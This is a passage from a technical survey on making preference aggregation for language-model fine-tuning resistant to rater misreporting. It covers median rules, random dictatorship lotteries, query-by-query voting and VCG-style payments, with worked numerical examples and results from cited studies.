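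In the main part of this rule, a false report can gain a rater at most 0.001, by replacing their second choice with their first or their last choice with their third. In the other part, the same report loses them about 0.0015, because it sometimes replaces a good output with a nearly worthless one. Honesty is therefore best for everyone with these utilities, and the rule achieves more than 97% of the best possible welfare for any set of rankings. A small enough δ brings this figure as close to 100% as desired.

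This rule does not refute the result for training methods, because a strategyproof method has to withstand raters of every kind, and a rater who valued their second choice at 0.5 could gain a lot by leaving it out. The example does show that the proof must use raters of other kinds, which the election does not include.

A theorem by Lederer covers near-ties but also leaves the welfare bound unproved. It concerns rules that never choose an option if everyone prefers some other option to it. When voters are almost indifferent between their top two options, such a rule can't guarantee an option ranked first by ℓ of n voters much more than an ℓ/n chance of winning, the chance it already has under uniform random dictatorship. The top-two rule above is not subject to this limit because it sometimes violates the condition by choosing an output that everyone ranks second, which leaves each rater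 only 0.001 worse off.

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, characterising all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility is still an open problem. Gibbard's second lottery theorem, published in 1978, does not settle it. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain that the theorem covers only methods with a finite number of possible reports, so it excludes those in which people report their utilities directly.

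### Strength of preference

The 1/k limit still holds for randomised methods if some raters can care much more than others, and the proof doesn't need Gibbard's theorems. Suppose each of k raters has a different favourite output and values all the others at 0. A keen rater values their favourite at 1, and a mild rater values theirs at 0.001.

1. Start with everyone mild. The probabilities of the k favourites add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/k or less.
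2. Make the rater who likes that output keen, and leave the others as they are. The output's probability cannot rise. If it did, the mild version of this rater would gain by pretending to be keen.
3. Choosing that output would now give a total utility of 1. The method gives at most 1/k from the keen rater and 0.001 from the rest.

Because the mild value can be arbitrarily small, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total with k raters. This holds even with noisy answers, randomised policies and reports of preference strength. The argument requires at least as many outputs as raters, a condition that a language model can meet. With only m < k outputs, choosing one uniformly at random would guarantee 1/m of the best total, which is more than 1/k, provided that all utilities are non-negative.

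Under the same condition, the limit is exact, because a uniform random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best total welfare. It picks each rater with probability 1/k and gives the chosen rater at least as much utility as the best policy would.

As in the earlier example of one rater against a hundred, a large proportional loss can be a small loss per rater. Only one rater cares much about the outcome here, so with 1,000 raters even the best policy has an average utility of about 0.001. The loss of nearly 1 per rater in the original argument occurs only when almost everyone cares about the same output. The proof establishes that loss for deterministic methods, and the longer lists of near-ties extend it to ranking-based lotteries that are strategyproof on every scale. The loss remains unproved for randomised methods that also use reports of preference strength.

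A Bradley–Terry fit reveals how strongly raters feel, but a strategyproof method can't give more influence to raters with strong preferences, because raters with weak ones could imitate them. It can still use the relative strength of a single rater's preferences, such as whether they like their second choice nearly as much as their first.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measured how much these relative strengths help when every voter's utilities run from 0 for their last choice to 1 for their first. With three options and many voters, the best strategyproof rule based only on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1% of the highest possible total utility. A strategyproof rule that also uses strengths guarantees more than 66%, but no strategyproof rule, with or without strengths, can guarantee 94%. The guarantees don't shrink towards zero as the number of voters grows, so the 1/k limit can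 be far too pessimistic when there are few outputs and everyone has the same amount at stake.

The guarantees get much worse as the number of options, m, grows. The paper's best rule for large m guarantees 0.37/m^(3/4) of the highest total, or about 0.04% with 10,000 options. The paper also shows that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than a constant times 1/m^(2/3).

### Shared features and ordinary data

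The election also relies on every output having its own feature. Shared features restrict the preferences that raters can have. Suppose the only feature is length and outputs can have 100, 200 or 300 words. Each rater then ranks either the longest or the shortest output first. A majority vote between those two is strategyproof and has no dictator, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem no longer applies. If all raters care equally about length, the vote also maximizes average utility.

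However, restricting the rankings doesn't solve the problem of preference strength. Suppose one rater gains 1 from the longest output and nine raters each gain 0.01 from the shortest. Majority rule picks the shortest, for a total gain of 0.09, when the longest would give 1. A uniform random dictatorship does better, with an expected total of about 0.18, but still worse than a coin toss between the two outputs, which gives 0.545.

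Wojtowicz and colleagues generalise this weakness of random dictatorships, measuring welfare as the gain over choosing at random. They note that linear preferences allow more strategyproof rules than the classical theorems do, including rules that settle each query by a vote. But they prove that if the possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, whatever odds it uses. The only exception is when the welfare measure counts just one person. In the worst cases, a small group has strong preferences and a large majority has weak opposing ones. Welfare can fall below the 1/k level here because utilities measured against random choice can be negative.

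The same researchers looked for such cases in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. They fitted each participant's weights separately and calculated how much welfare a random dictatorship would lose. The loss was limited in all four datasets, and smaller where the average majority was larger. People choosing kidney recipients or food donations mostly agreed on what counted in an option's favour but differed in how much it counted. The 2,387 people who compared language-model responses disagreed more about whether something counted for or against an option, and some would have been worse off than under random choice.

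Under ordinary disagreement, guaranteed truthfulness loses much less welfare than in the worst case. For example, if 70% of a large pool value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 30% value them the other way round, always choosing A gives an average value of 0.70. A random dictatorship gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 83% of the best result, however many raters there are. The four datasets also suggest losses well below the worst case, but they contain estimates of people's preferences on chosen features. If the features miss something that a minority cares about intensely, the estimated loss will be too low.

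### Three ways around the limit

Each of these results relies on premises that a developer might be able to relax. One option is to restrict the preferences the method must handle. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of single-peaked preferences, where each person has an ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they are from that point. Choosing the median of the ideal points is then strategyproof. The chapter also discusses separable preferences, which let people vote on each issue independently. It cautions that helpfulness and harmlessness may not be separable, since a very helpful answer can carry some risk of harm.

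Restrictions on preference strength can also help. Lederer describes a rule that chooses an option outright if all but one voter rank it first, and otherwise acts as a uniform random dictatorship. It is strategyproof if every voter's first choice beats their second by at least as much as their second beats their last. But with four or more options and enough voters, no strategyproof rule can always choose the option that wins every majority comparison, even if the designer knows exactly which utilities go with each ranking. A developer also can't choose what raters want, and the guarantee doesn't cover anyone whose preferences fall outside the restriction.

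Another option is to tolerate a small gain from lying. In the example with four outputs and δ = 0.001, choosing the output that the most raters rank in their top two lets a rater gain at most 0.001 by lying and achieves more than 99% of the best welfare. Exact truthfulness would limit a deterministic method to about 1/k of the best welfare, so nearly all of the loss comes from requiring truthfulness about differences that hardly matter to anyone. The top-two rule doesn't provide a similar guarantee when raters' second choices are much worse than their first, and a method for general use needs one. Kleine Buening and colleagues pursue approximate truthfulness with a median of separately fitted weights.

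Finally, a developer can use payments. The argument about keen and mild raters assumes that a mild rater can claim to be keen for free. If that claim cost 0.5, a rater who values the output at 0.001 would not make it, while one who values it at 1 might. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that a family of payment rules, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, maximises total utility exactly while keeping everyone truthful. This requires people to value outcomes in money, and to value each extra unit of money equally.

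## Aggregation rules that limit the gain from lying without payment

Suppose a system's answers can vary only in length. Three raters put weights of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 on length, so one prefers long answers and two prefer short ones. The developer combines the weights into one number, then trains the system to give the longest answers it can if that number is positive and the shortest if it is negative. The mean is about −0.07, which produces short answers. But if the first rater reports 1 instead of 0.2, the mean rises to 0.2 and the answers become long. The median is −0.1 with or without the lie. The first rater could change it only by reporting a weight below −0.1, which would lower the median when they want it higher.

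Hervé Moulin analysed such rules in 1980, and *Aggregation* presents his theorem as a tool for designing strategyproof votes when preferences are single-peaked. Under the median rule, a voter whose ideal point lies above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher number, and the voter at the median already has their ideal result. With an even number of voters, the usual practice of averaging the two middle reports makes the rule manipulable. For reports of −0.3, −0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, that average is −0.025, and the voter at 0.05 can raise it to 0.05 by reporting 0.2. Moulin's rules avoid this by adding fixed ballots, which the designer chooses before anyone votes.

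Like the majority vote on length in the previous section, a median ignores how strongly people feel. If three people place weights of 3, −0.1 and −0.1 on length, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, the median produces the shortest answers. These give a total utility of −2.8, while the longest answers would give 2.8.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to several features and to weights that the developer has to estimate from comparisons. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

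1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately. This gives an MLE, θ̂ᵢ, for each rater i.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set containing all the weights that the rater's answers leave plausible.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible pick and collect the resulting medians.
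4. Judge each policy by its average score under whichever of these medians is worst for it, and choose the policy with the best worst case.

The last step is the pessimistic one. It guards against a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

The confidence set contains every θ for which

‖θ̂ᵢ − θ‖ ≤ f, where f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, k is the number of raters, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one rater's set misses the weights behind their answers. The double bars denote the length of a vector v, computed as √(vᵀΣᵢv), where Σᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over the rater's comparisons and x is the difference between the two outputs' features. The set is therefore narrow in directions where the compared outputs differed a lot and wide where they hardly differed.

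In the example with weights of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, suppose each estimate has a margin of 0.05 either way. The possible medians run from −0.15 to −0.05, all negative, so the method chooses the shortest answers. With margins of 0.15, the medians run from −0.25 to 0.05. Any other length is now worse than medium under at least one of them, so the method chooses medium length.

In that situation, the rater with a true weight of −0.1 can gain by exaggerating. If they answer as though their weight were −0.3, the medians run from −0.45 to −0.15, the answers become as short as possible, and the rater's utility rises from 0 to 0.1. Because of such cases, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights, provided the policy can set each feature independently.

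### How much a liar can gain

Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i gains at most

C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The constant C includes a factor of 2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB), where L and B are the maximum lengths of a feature vector and a weight vector. This factor is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 22 when LB is 3, so the second case needs about 19 times as many comparisons for the same bound. Someone with very strong preferences picks the same option almost every time, so their answers reveal little about how strong those preferences are.

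The coefficient κᵢ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the policy they cover worst. It is the largest length, over all possible policies, of a policy's average feature vector, measured using the inverse of Σᵢ.

Guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset usually require good coverage of only the best policy. Strategyproofness requires more because it has to hold whatever the other raters report. Those reports could lead the method to almost any policy, so the rater's honest choices have to provide enough information about how much they value that policy. Suppose a rater mostly compares short, polite responses with long, rude ones. Their choices reveal a lot about how they would like a short, polite policy but little about a long, polite one. If the typical difference between compared responses is 1 along the short-polite versus long-rude contrast and 0.1 along the long-polite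 versus short-rude contrast, the coverage figure (higher is worse) is 1.4 for the short, polite policy and 14 for the long, polite one. The bound depends on the higher figure, so matching the protection that 1.4 would give takes 100 times as many comparisons.

κᵢ depends on the pairs and not on the answers, so a rater can't change it, but a developer can lower it by choosing more varied pairs. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that a weaker guarantee, that honesty is nearly a rater's best strategy when everyone else is honest, requires coverage only of the policy that honest reports produce.

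At realistic dataset sizes, the bound may be too loose to limit the gain from lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyze Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between language-model responses, using 15 features and an average of 57 comparisons per person. Suppose each feature runs from −1 to 1 and the comparisons cover all of them evenly, so that Σᵢ is the identity matrix. Then κᵢ is 3.9 and √(15/57) is 0.51, so their product is about 2. The factor inside C is at least 4, which brings the bound to about 8 if the rest of the constant is close to 1. But a rater whose weight vector has length 1 gains at most 7.7 by moving from their worst policy to their best. The true gain from lying may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that for a dataset of this size.

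### How much welfare the median loses

Theorem 4.2 concerns the loss in average utility when everyone reports honestly. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

C₁ × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × κ*

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and κ* is the coverage figure for the best policy, taken from the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the mean of the raters' weights, and the second for errors in the estimates.

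Because the second term has a factor of k, ten times as many raters would each need to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The factor comes from a step in the proof that replaces true weights with estimates one rater at a time and adds up the effects. It is probably larger than necessary. If every estimate of a weight is within 0.1 of the truth, their median is also within 0.1 of the true median, however many raters there are. A proof using this fact could avoid the factor of k, although the errors would then add up across features.

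The first term has a more serious problem because it relies on a lemma that the median of the raters' weights approaches the mean as the number of raters grows. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around their mean, but not in general. Suppose 20% of raters weight length at 0.9 and the other 80% at −0.1. The mean is 0.1 and the median is −0.1, so the method chooses the shortest answers and gives an average utility of −0.1, when the longest would give 0.1. More raters and more comparisons don't reduce this loss. The claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues that the method converges to the best policy therefore needs an extra assumption that rules out a minority that cares much more than the majority.

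They also argue that exaggeration cannot make the result worse for the group because it only helps protect the correct sign of each weight, but this argument fails for the same reason. With weights of 3, −0.1 and −0.1 and margins of 0.15, the method chooses medium-length answers if everyone is honest, and the total utility is 0. If both mild raters exaggerate to −0.3, it chooses the shortest answers and the total falls to −2.8.

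### When features depend on each other

Both theorems assume that the average feature values policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, the equivalent of a rectangle in any number of dimensions. This means a policy can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the features are length and politeness, the system must be able to produce every combination, including long, rude answers and short, polite ones. Under this assumption, the best policy for a given set of medians sets each feature to the end of its range favoured by the sign of its median, and raters can treat each feature as a separate vote.

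The two outputs from the earlier examples, F = (1/2, 1/2) and G = (3/4, 0), violate this condition. A policy can get more of the first feature only by giving up some of the second. Suppose three raters have weights (2, 0.6), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and data is unlimited, so the estimates are exact.

- With honest reports, the medians are 1 and 0.6. F scores 0.80 and G scores 0.75, so the method chooses F. The first rater gets 1.3.
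- If the first rater reports (2, 0), the second median falls to 0. F scores 0.50 and G still scores 0.75, so the method chooses G. The first rater gets 1.5.

The first rater likes the second feature, but they like the first one twice as much as the median rater does and can get more of it only by understating their interest in the second. Any report below 0.5 for the second feature would work. Here the lie also helps the group, raising total utility from 2.3 to 3.0. If the third rater's weights were (1, 3), the same lie would work just as well but would lower the total from 3.3 to 3.0.

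Many features of real text depend on each other. For example, an answer that covers more facts tends to be longer. Even when features are independent, the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can give raters a reason to misreport, because it keeps the policy from reaching the extremes. Suppose a system has one long and one short output, with length features of 1 and −1. The two are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. If three raters report their true weights on length of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the median is −0.1 and the short output is 55% likely. If the median rater reports −0.3 instead, the short output becomes 65% likely, which that rater prefers. Every rater who cares only about the outputs has a reason to exaggerate as far as the method allows, and the median becomes a majority vote on each feature's direction.

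The guarantee also covers only raters who act alone. Suppose three raters have weights of (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −1) on two independent features that run from −1 to 1. Both medians are negative, so the first two raters each get −2. If these two each claim to like the feature the other likes, both medians become positive and each gets 2.

### The cost of fitting each rater separately

A separate fit needs enough comparisons from every rater, and in practice many raters give too few. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their separate fits for the four datasets described earlier on choices they had held back. The fits predicted 88% of the held-back choices about who should receive a kidney, where there were five features and an average of 480 comparisons per person, but only 60% of those about trolley problems, where there were 20 features and 69 comparisons per person. The log loss, which penalises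 confident mistakes, was 1.005 on the trolley problems, worse than the 0.693 from giving both options in every choice a 50% probability.

Sparse data can also bias the median towards zero. If a rater never compares outputs that differ on some feature, a fit that penalizes large weights gives that feature a weight of zero. When 60 of 100 raters are in this position, the median estimate is zero even if the other 40 all like the feature. A pooled fit would use the 40 raters' answers, but it would also let a single false report change the shared scores.

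### Voting query by query

A developer can hold a vote on each query instead of taking medians of weights, a method Wojtowicz and colleagues call voting by issues. A query is a choice between two options that the system will face in use. The method uses each rater's reported weights to work out which option they prefer, and records a vote of +1 for the first option or −1 for the second. A function f converts the votes into a number between −1 and 1, and the system picks the first option with probability (1 + f)/2. When one more rater votes for an option, that option must not become less likely, and when all raters agree, the system must pick the option they prefer.

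Raters gain nothing by exaggerating under this rule, because multiplying all of a rater's weights by ten changes none of their votes. As in the lottery described earlier, honesty is best on every query because reversing a vote can only hurt the rater on that query and has no effect on any other.

Under this rule, the developer can choose a function that takes a simple majority on some queries and gives doctors extra weight on medical ones, as long as the developer fixes it before seeing any reports. In the example with F and G, two of the three raters prefer G, so G wins a majority vote and the first rater gets 1.5 without lying.

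Voting query by query avoids the hyperrectangle condition because the system's answer to one query doesn't restrict its answer to another. But each query must have exactly two options. A real prompt has many possible answers, and with three or more options the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again unless the developer restricts the preferences or adds randomness to the rule.

The proof also assumes that raters report their weights directly, so it doesn't cover estimating those weights from noisy answers. Suppose a developer infers one vote from 25 comparisons of the same pair, and a rater who answers honestly picks their preferred option 60% of the time. The inferred vote then matches their preference with a probability of 85%. If they pick that option every time, the vote is certain to match, so exaggerating their answers still helps them.

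### A lottery in a single model

When f is an average of the votes with fixed weights, the result is a random dictatorship, in which the system picks one rater with probability equal to that rater's weight and follows their vote. If the weights are equal and 60% of the votes go to the first option, the system picks it 60% of the time. The weights can differ between raters, and a rater does best by voting honestly even without knowing them.

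Implemented literally, this lottery needs a separate model for every rater and a random draw for every query. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can replace it. They take the impact vector of each rater's ideal model, which summarises that model's value to every rater, and average these vectors using the lottery's odds. They then find the model weights whose sampled choices have exactly this average impact. These weights are unique, apart from differences that affect no query.

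Suppose the only feature is length. Half of the queries offer options that differ in length by 1, and half offer options that differ by 2. Sixty per cent of raters always want the longer option. The lottery would pick it 60% of the time on both kinds of query. A single model with a weight of 0.244 on length picks it 56% of the time on the first kind and 62% on the second. A rater who values each unit of length at 1 gains an average of 0.15 per query over a coin toss under either the lottery or the model. The two also give the same average utility to every other rater whose utility depends only on the features. If all the raters agree on everything, no finite weights match the lottery exactly, because the model would have to pick the preferred option with probability 1, but larger weights come as close as the developer likes.

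The table gives the welfare losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues found for this lottery in their four datasets, with equal odds for every rater. Welfare is again the gain over choosing at random, and losses are relative to the policy that maximises average utility.

| Choices about | Average gap between majority and minority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recipients | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
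| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A gap of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split. If every query had the same split and everyone had the same amount at stake, the loss would be one minus the gap, or 40% for the language-model responses. The actual loss is lower in all four datasets, at least partly because majorities vary in size and the lottery's loss is small where nearly everyone agrees.

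The language-model figures come from the 2,387 people in Community Alignment who made at least 20 comparisons. The full dataset contains over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in five countries. In all four datasets, when simulated choices were nearly free of noise, the lottery also spread welfare more evenly across people than either standard RLHF or the policy with the highest average.

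These results measure how much is lost by using rules meant to encourage honesty, but they don't show whether people would be honest under those rules. The researchers treated each person's fitted weights as their true preferences. For the trolley problems, where the fits predicted choices poorly, errors in the weights probably made people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% may be too high.

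### Why the worst case depends on the zero point

If each of k people is equally likely to be chosen as dictator and no utilities are negative, random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that it can achieve almost none, because they set the zero point of utility differently, at the result of a coin toss.

Suppose three raters face three queries, each with options X and Y. On each query, a different rater prefers Y by 3, and the other two prefer X by 1. Choosing Y every time is best for the group, and every rater prefers it to choosing X every time. The table gives the three raters' total utility over the three queries.

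| Rule | Zero = each rater's worse option | Zero = a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Y on every query | 9 | 1.5 |
| Coin toss | 7.5 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 7 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | 6 | −1.5 |

In the first column no utility is negative, and random dictatorship achieves 78% of the best total, well above the guaranteed third. In the second column its total is −0.5, whatever the lottery's odds. The behaviour is the same in both columns, and in both the total is 2 units below the best.

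Both measures are valid. The 1/k guarantee can look reassuring simply because a coin toss already earns most of the available utility. Measuring utility relative to the coin toss shows whether using the votes was better than ignoring them, but it can turn a modest loss into a very large ratio when the best policy is barely better than chance.

Majority voting also does badly here, since it picks X on all three queries although every rater would prefer Y on all three. *Aggregation* states that voting separately on each issue generally fails Pareto efficiency, the requirement that a rule never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the weaker guarantee that their rules do what everyone wants when all the raters have identical preferences.

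### Limiting a group to its share of the population

The rules described so far require a record of which rater gave which answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* shows that a developer who has only pooled comparisons cannot run a random dictatorship over the raters' first choices when there are three or more outputs. Suppose one third of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, one third rank them B, A, C, and one third rank them C, A, B. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two thirds to one third. The results are the same if two thirds of raters rank the outputs A, B, C and the rest rank them C, B, A. A random dictatorship should give B a one-third chance in the first case and none in the second, but the pooled comparisons are identical.

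Pooled comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of raters who rank an output first. Those raters choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed u, the output's lowest win rate against any other output. The proposed rule gives each output a probability proportional to its u. In both populations above, u is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of the others, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

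The paper then asks how far a group can promote its favourite. A group consists of everyone who ranks the same output first, and w is its true share of the population. A rule has population-bounded manipulability if, whatever false rankings a single group submits, the probability of its favourite stays at or below

γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1

Under any such rule, a group can make its favourite certain to win only if the group is the whole population. A larger γ₁ gives better protection. Random dictatorship achieves γ₁ = 1, which limits the favourite's probability of winning to the group's true share of the population. The proposed rule achieves γ₁ = γ₂ = 1/2, so a group with 10% of the population can raise that probability to at most 55%. A tighter limit, u/(u + 1 − w), depends on the favourite's lowest win rate.

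In one of the paper's examples, 30% of raters rank the outputs A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Under a Borda count, A wins. If B's supporters falsely report B, C, A to push A down, B's probability of winning rises from 0 to 1. Under the proposed rule, the same lie raises it from 36% to 45%, which is the group's share of the population and the most that the tighter limit allows.

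The paper makes clear that this property is not strategyproofness. It limits the outcome a group can reach by lying, but not how much the group gains, and B's supporters in the example gain. It also treats a group's utility as the probability of its first choice, so it does not cover people who would lie to get their second choice instead of their third.

A rule can have a high limit without making lying easy. Suppose ten equal groups each have a different favourite output, and nine of them rank the tenth group's favourite second. That output wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the others, and the rule gives it a probability of 50% when everyone is honest. The tenth group is only 10% of the population, but its favourite does well because every other group ranks it second.

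The researchers tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They compared it with RLHF without a drift penalty and with Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A single group that lied raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning, and 0.0009 under a version of the new rule that slightly favours outputs with a high u.

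With this protection, people liked the result less often. The basic rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. Strengthening the rule's preference for outputs with a high u raised its figure to 78%, but some groups' favourites then had almost no chance of being selected.

The paper also fine-tuned a small language model on simulated preferences about colours, expertise and writing style. Those tests measured how often people would prefer the model's answers and how closely those answers matched each group's share of the population. In the colour test, the basic rule gave the worst-served group only 9% of its proportional share, compared with essentially nothing under direct preference optimization. None of these tests included raters who lied.

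## Charging participants for their effect on the outcome

Medians and lotteries limit what a lie can achieve. A developer who can charge money could instead let raters influence the outcome freely and bill them for any harm their influence does to the others. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed this idea between 1961 and 1973, and economists call the result the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays the amount by which their taking part reduces the others' total value, as measured by the others' reports.

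In the earlier example showing the weakness of Pessimistic Social Welfare, output F gives each of the two raters 1/2, while G gives the first rater 3/4 and the second nothing. If both are honest, the mechanism chooses F. The second rater would have got F without the first, so the first pays nothing and keeps 1/2. If the first rater lies and the mechanism switches to G, the second loses 1/2 and the first must pay that amount. The first rater gets 3/4 from G but keeps only 1/4 after the payment. Lying therefore leaves the first rater 1/4 worse off, which is exactly how much it lowers the raters' total utility.

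Honest raters can owe money too. Without the second rater, the mechanism would have chosen G, and the first rater would have received 3/4 instead of 1/2. The second rater therefore pays 1/4, the amount the first rater lost, and is left with 1/4.

### One model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the idea to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size, w, and a reward model that gives every possible output a value. Values can't be negative, and the developer scales them so that each group's highest value is 1 or its values add up to 1. Training then maximises

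W = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(policy) − D(policy, initial model)

where vᵢ is the average value that a member of group i gets from the policy's outputs and D is a penalty for drifting from the initial model. D can be the usual β × KL or one of several other measures of distance.

Without payments, groups usually have a reason to lie even if they report their sizes honestly. A group that values all outputs equally can't gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that a group that values some outputs more than others, and places some value even on its least favourite, can always gain by understating the value of that least favourite, whatever the other groups report. When the values must add up to 1, the group also overstates the value of its favourite. The proof assumes that the trained model gives every output some probability, as it does with a KL penalty.

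A second theorem covers groups that already give some output a value of zero. It uses a function t(x), which estimates how much the group gains by slightly raising its reported value for output x. For the KL penalty, the formula simplifies to

t(x) = [value of x − the group's average value under the trained model] / β

When each group's highest value is fixed at 1, a group gains by overstating outputs it likes more than average and understating those it likes less, as long as it can still move its reported values in those directions. A group that values every output at either 0 or 1 can't exaggerate any further, so it does best by reporting honestly. When the values must add up to 1, the theorem needs extra conditions, because raising one value means lowering another.

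For example, suppose two groups have one member each, the initial model produces A and B equally often, and β = 1. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.5, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. If both report honestly, the trained model produces A 38% of the time and group 1's expected value is 0.689. If group 1 instead reports that it values B at 0, A's share rises to 50% and group 1's expected value rises to 0.750.

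### The payment and why honesty is best

The original VCG payment counts only harm to other participants, but here the objective also contains a penalty that belongs to nobody. Sun and colleagues include it by using a generalised form called the affine maximiser payment. Let W₋ᵢ be the training objective without group i's own value. Group i pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(model trained without group i) − W₋ᵢ(model trained with group i)

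In the example, group 1 pays 0.028 if it is honest and keeps 0.661. If it lies, it pays 0.120 and keeps 0.630.

Honesty is a group's best strategy, whether or not the other groups are honest. After paying, a group has its own true value for the trained model plus W₋ᵢ for that model, minus W₋ᵢ for the model trained without the group. The group's report can't affect the last term. The first two add up to the objective that training maximises when the group is honest, so lying can't increase their sum.

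The same calculation shows that an honest group is never worse off for taking part, even if it could stay out and still use, for free, the model trained without it.

Sun and colleagues also prove that, for the KL and χ² penalties, any other payment that makes honesty best differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The developer can therefore add a fixed fee or subsidy, but can't change how much more a group pays when it switches from one report to another. If payments can't be negative, theirs is also the lowest possible. If, in addition, no honest group may end up with less than zero, any extra fee must be almost zero in some cases.

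The result also holds approximately when the reward models contain some error. If the value the developer uses for each output is within ε of the reported value, a group of size w gains at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. With values between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.05, the gain is at most 0.1 per member. However, the bound depends on the largest error on any output, and a reward model can be very inaccurate on outputs unlike its training data.

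### Experiments with simulated lies

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, the first group wanted faithful summaries and the second wanted summaries of high general quality. The ratio of group sizes was 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3. To save computation, they trained a separate language model on each reward model, blended the two trained models in different proportions, and used the training rule to choose from the resulting finite set.

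The simulations tested two kinds of lie. In the first, a group overstated its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group. In the second, a group subtracted part of the other group's reward model from its own, to make outputs the other group liked look bad. Both lies could increase the liar's value when there were no payments, but with payments, honesty gave the best result in every case.

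The researchers also simulated three groups that wanted helpful, harmless and funny answers, using another team's published results. In the case shown in the table, the groups have 4, 5 and 3 members, and the first overstates its size. Each payment is the difference between the reported value and what the group keeps.

| Size claimed by group 1 | Value to group 1 | Payment | What group 1 keeps | Total value to all groups |
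|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming 6 members changes nothing because the rule still chooses the same blend. Claiming 8 reduces both the group's value after payment and the total value to all groups by 2.26.

These experiments provide more evidence about the incentive to lie than about the remedy. The proof guarantees that participants can't gain by lying when the rule picks the exact best model from a fixed set, so the simulations mainly confirm that the researchers calculated the payments correctly. No person or organisation decided what to report, and most groups cared about only one trait.

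In a test on artificial data with five groups and ten outputs, one group shifted some of its reported value from its least favourite output to its favourite. Averaged over 100,000 draws, a shift of 0.001 raised the value the group got from the model by 0.0011 but left it 0.00001 worse off after payment. Doubling the shift nearly quadrupled that loss, and a shift of 0.1 produced a loss of 0.0056. A small exaggeration therefore leaves the group almost no worse off, so a group with even a slight outside reason to exaggerate would do so. The harm to total value would also be small, because the exaggerating group bears all of it.

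### From reward models to rater feedback

Raters supply comparisons rather than complete reward models, a case that Sun and colleagues leave to future work. Calculating VCG payments requires knowing how much each rater values the outcome, and a single model fitted to all raters' comparisons doesn't provide that. Landolt and colleagues therefore calculate the payments from a separate model fitted to each rater's comparisons.

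The mechanism chooses which pairs to compare before it sees any answers, using a statistical method that spreads the comparisons across all the features. With d features and K comparisons per participant, a participant's gain from misreporting has an upper limit roughly proportional to d/√K. The same limit applies to an honest participant's loss from taking part, while the limit on the shortfall in total value is roughly that amount multiplied by the number of participants. In a repeated version, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average per round falls towards zero.

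The guarantee requires more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons per participant. With d = 15 features, that is more than 120, about twice the average of 57 in the Community Alignment data described earlier. The guarantee also requires the developer to know how reliably each person picks the option they prefer. If the developer underestimates this reliability by half, the fitted values will be twice the true values. In the simulation with three groups, this kind of error would have the same effect as doubling the first group's claimed size, and would leave an honest group with a loss of 1.83.

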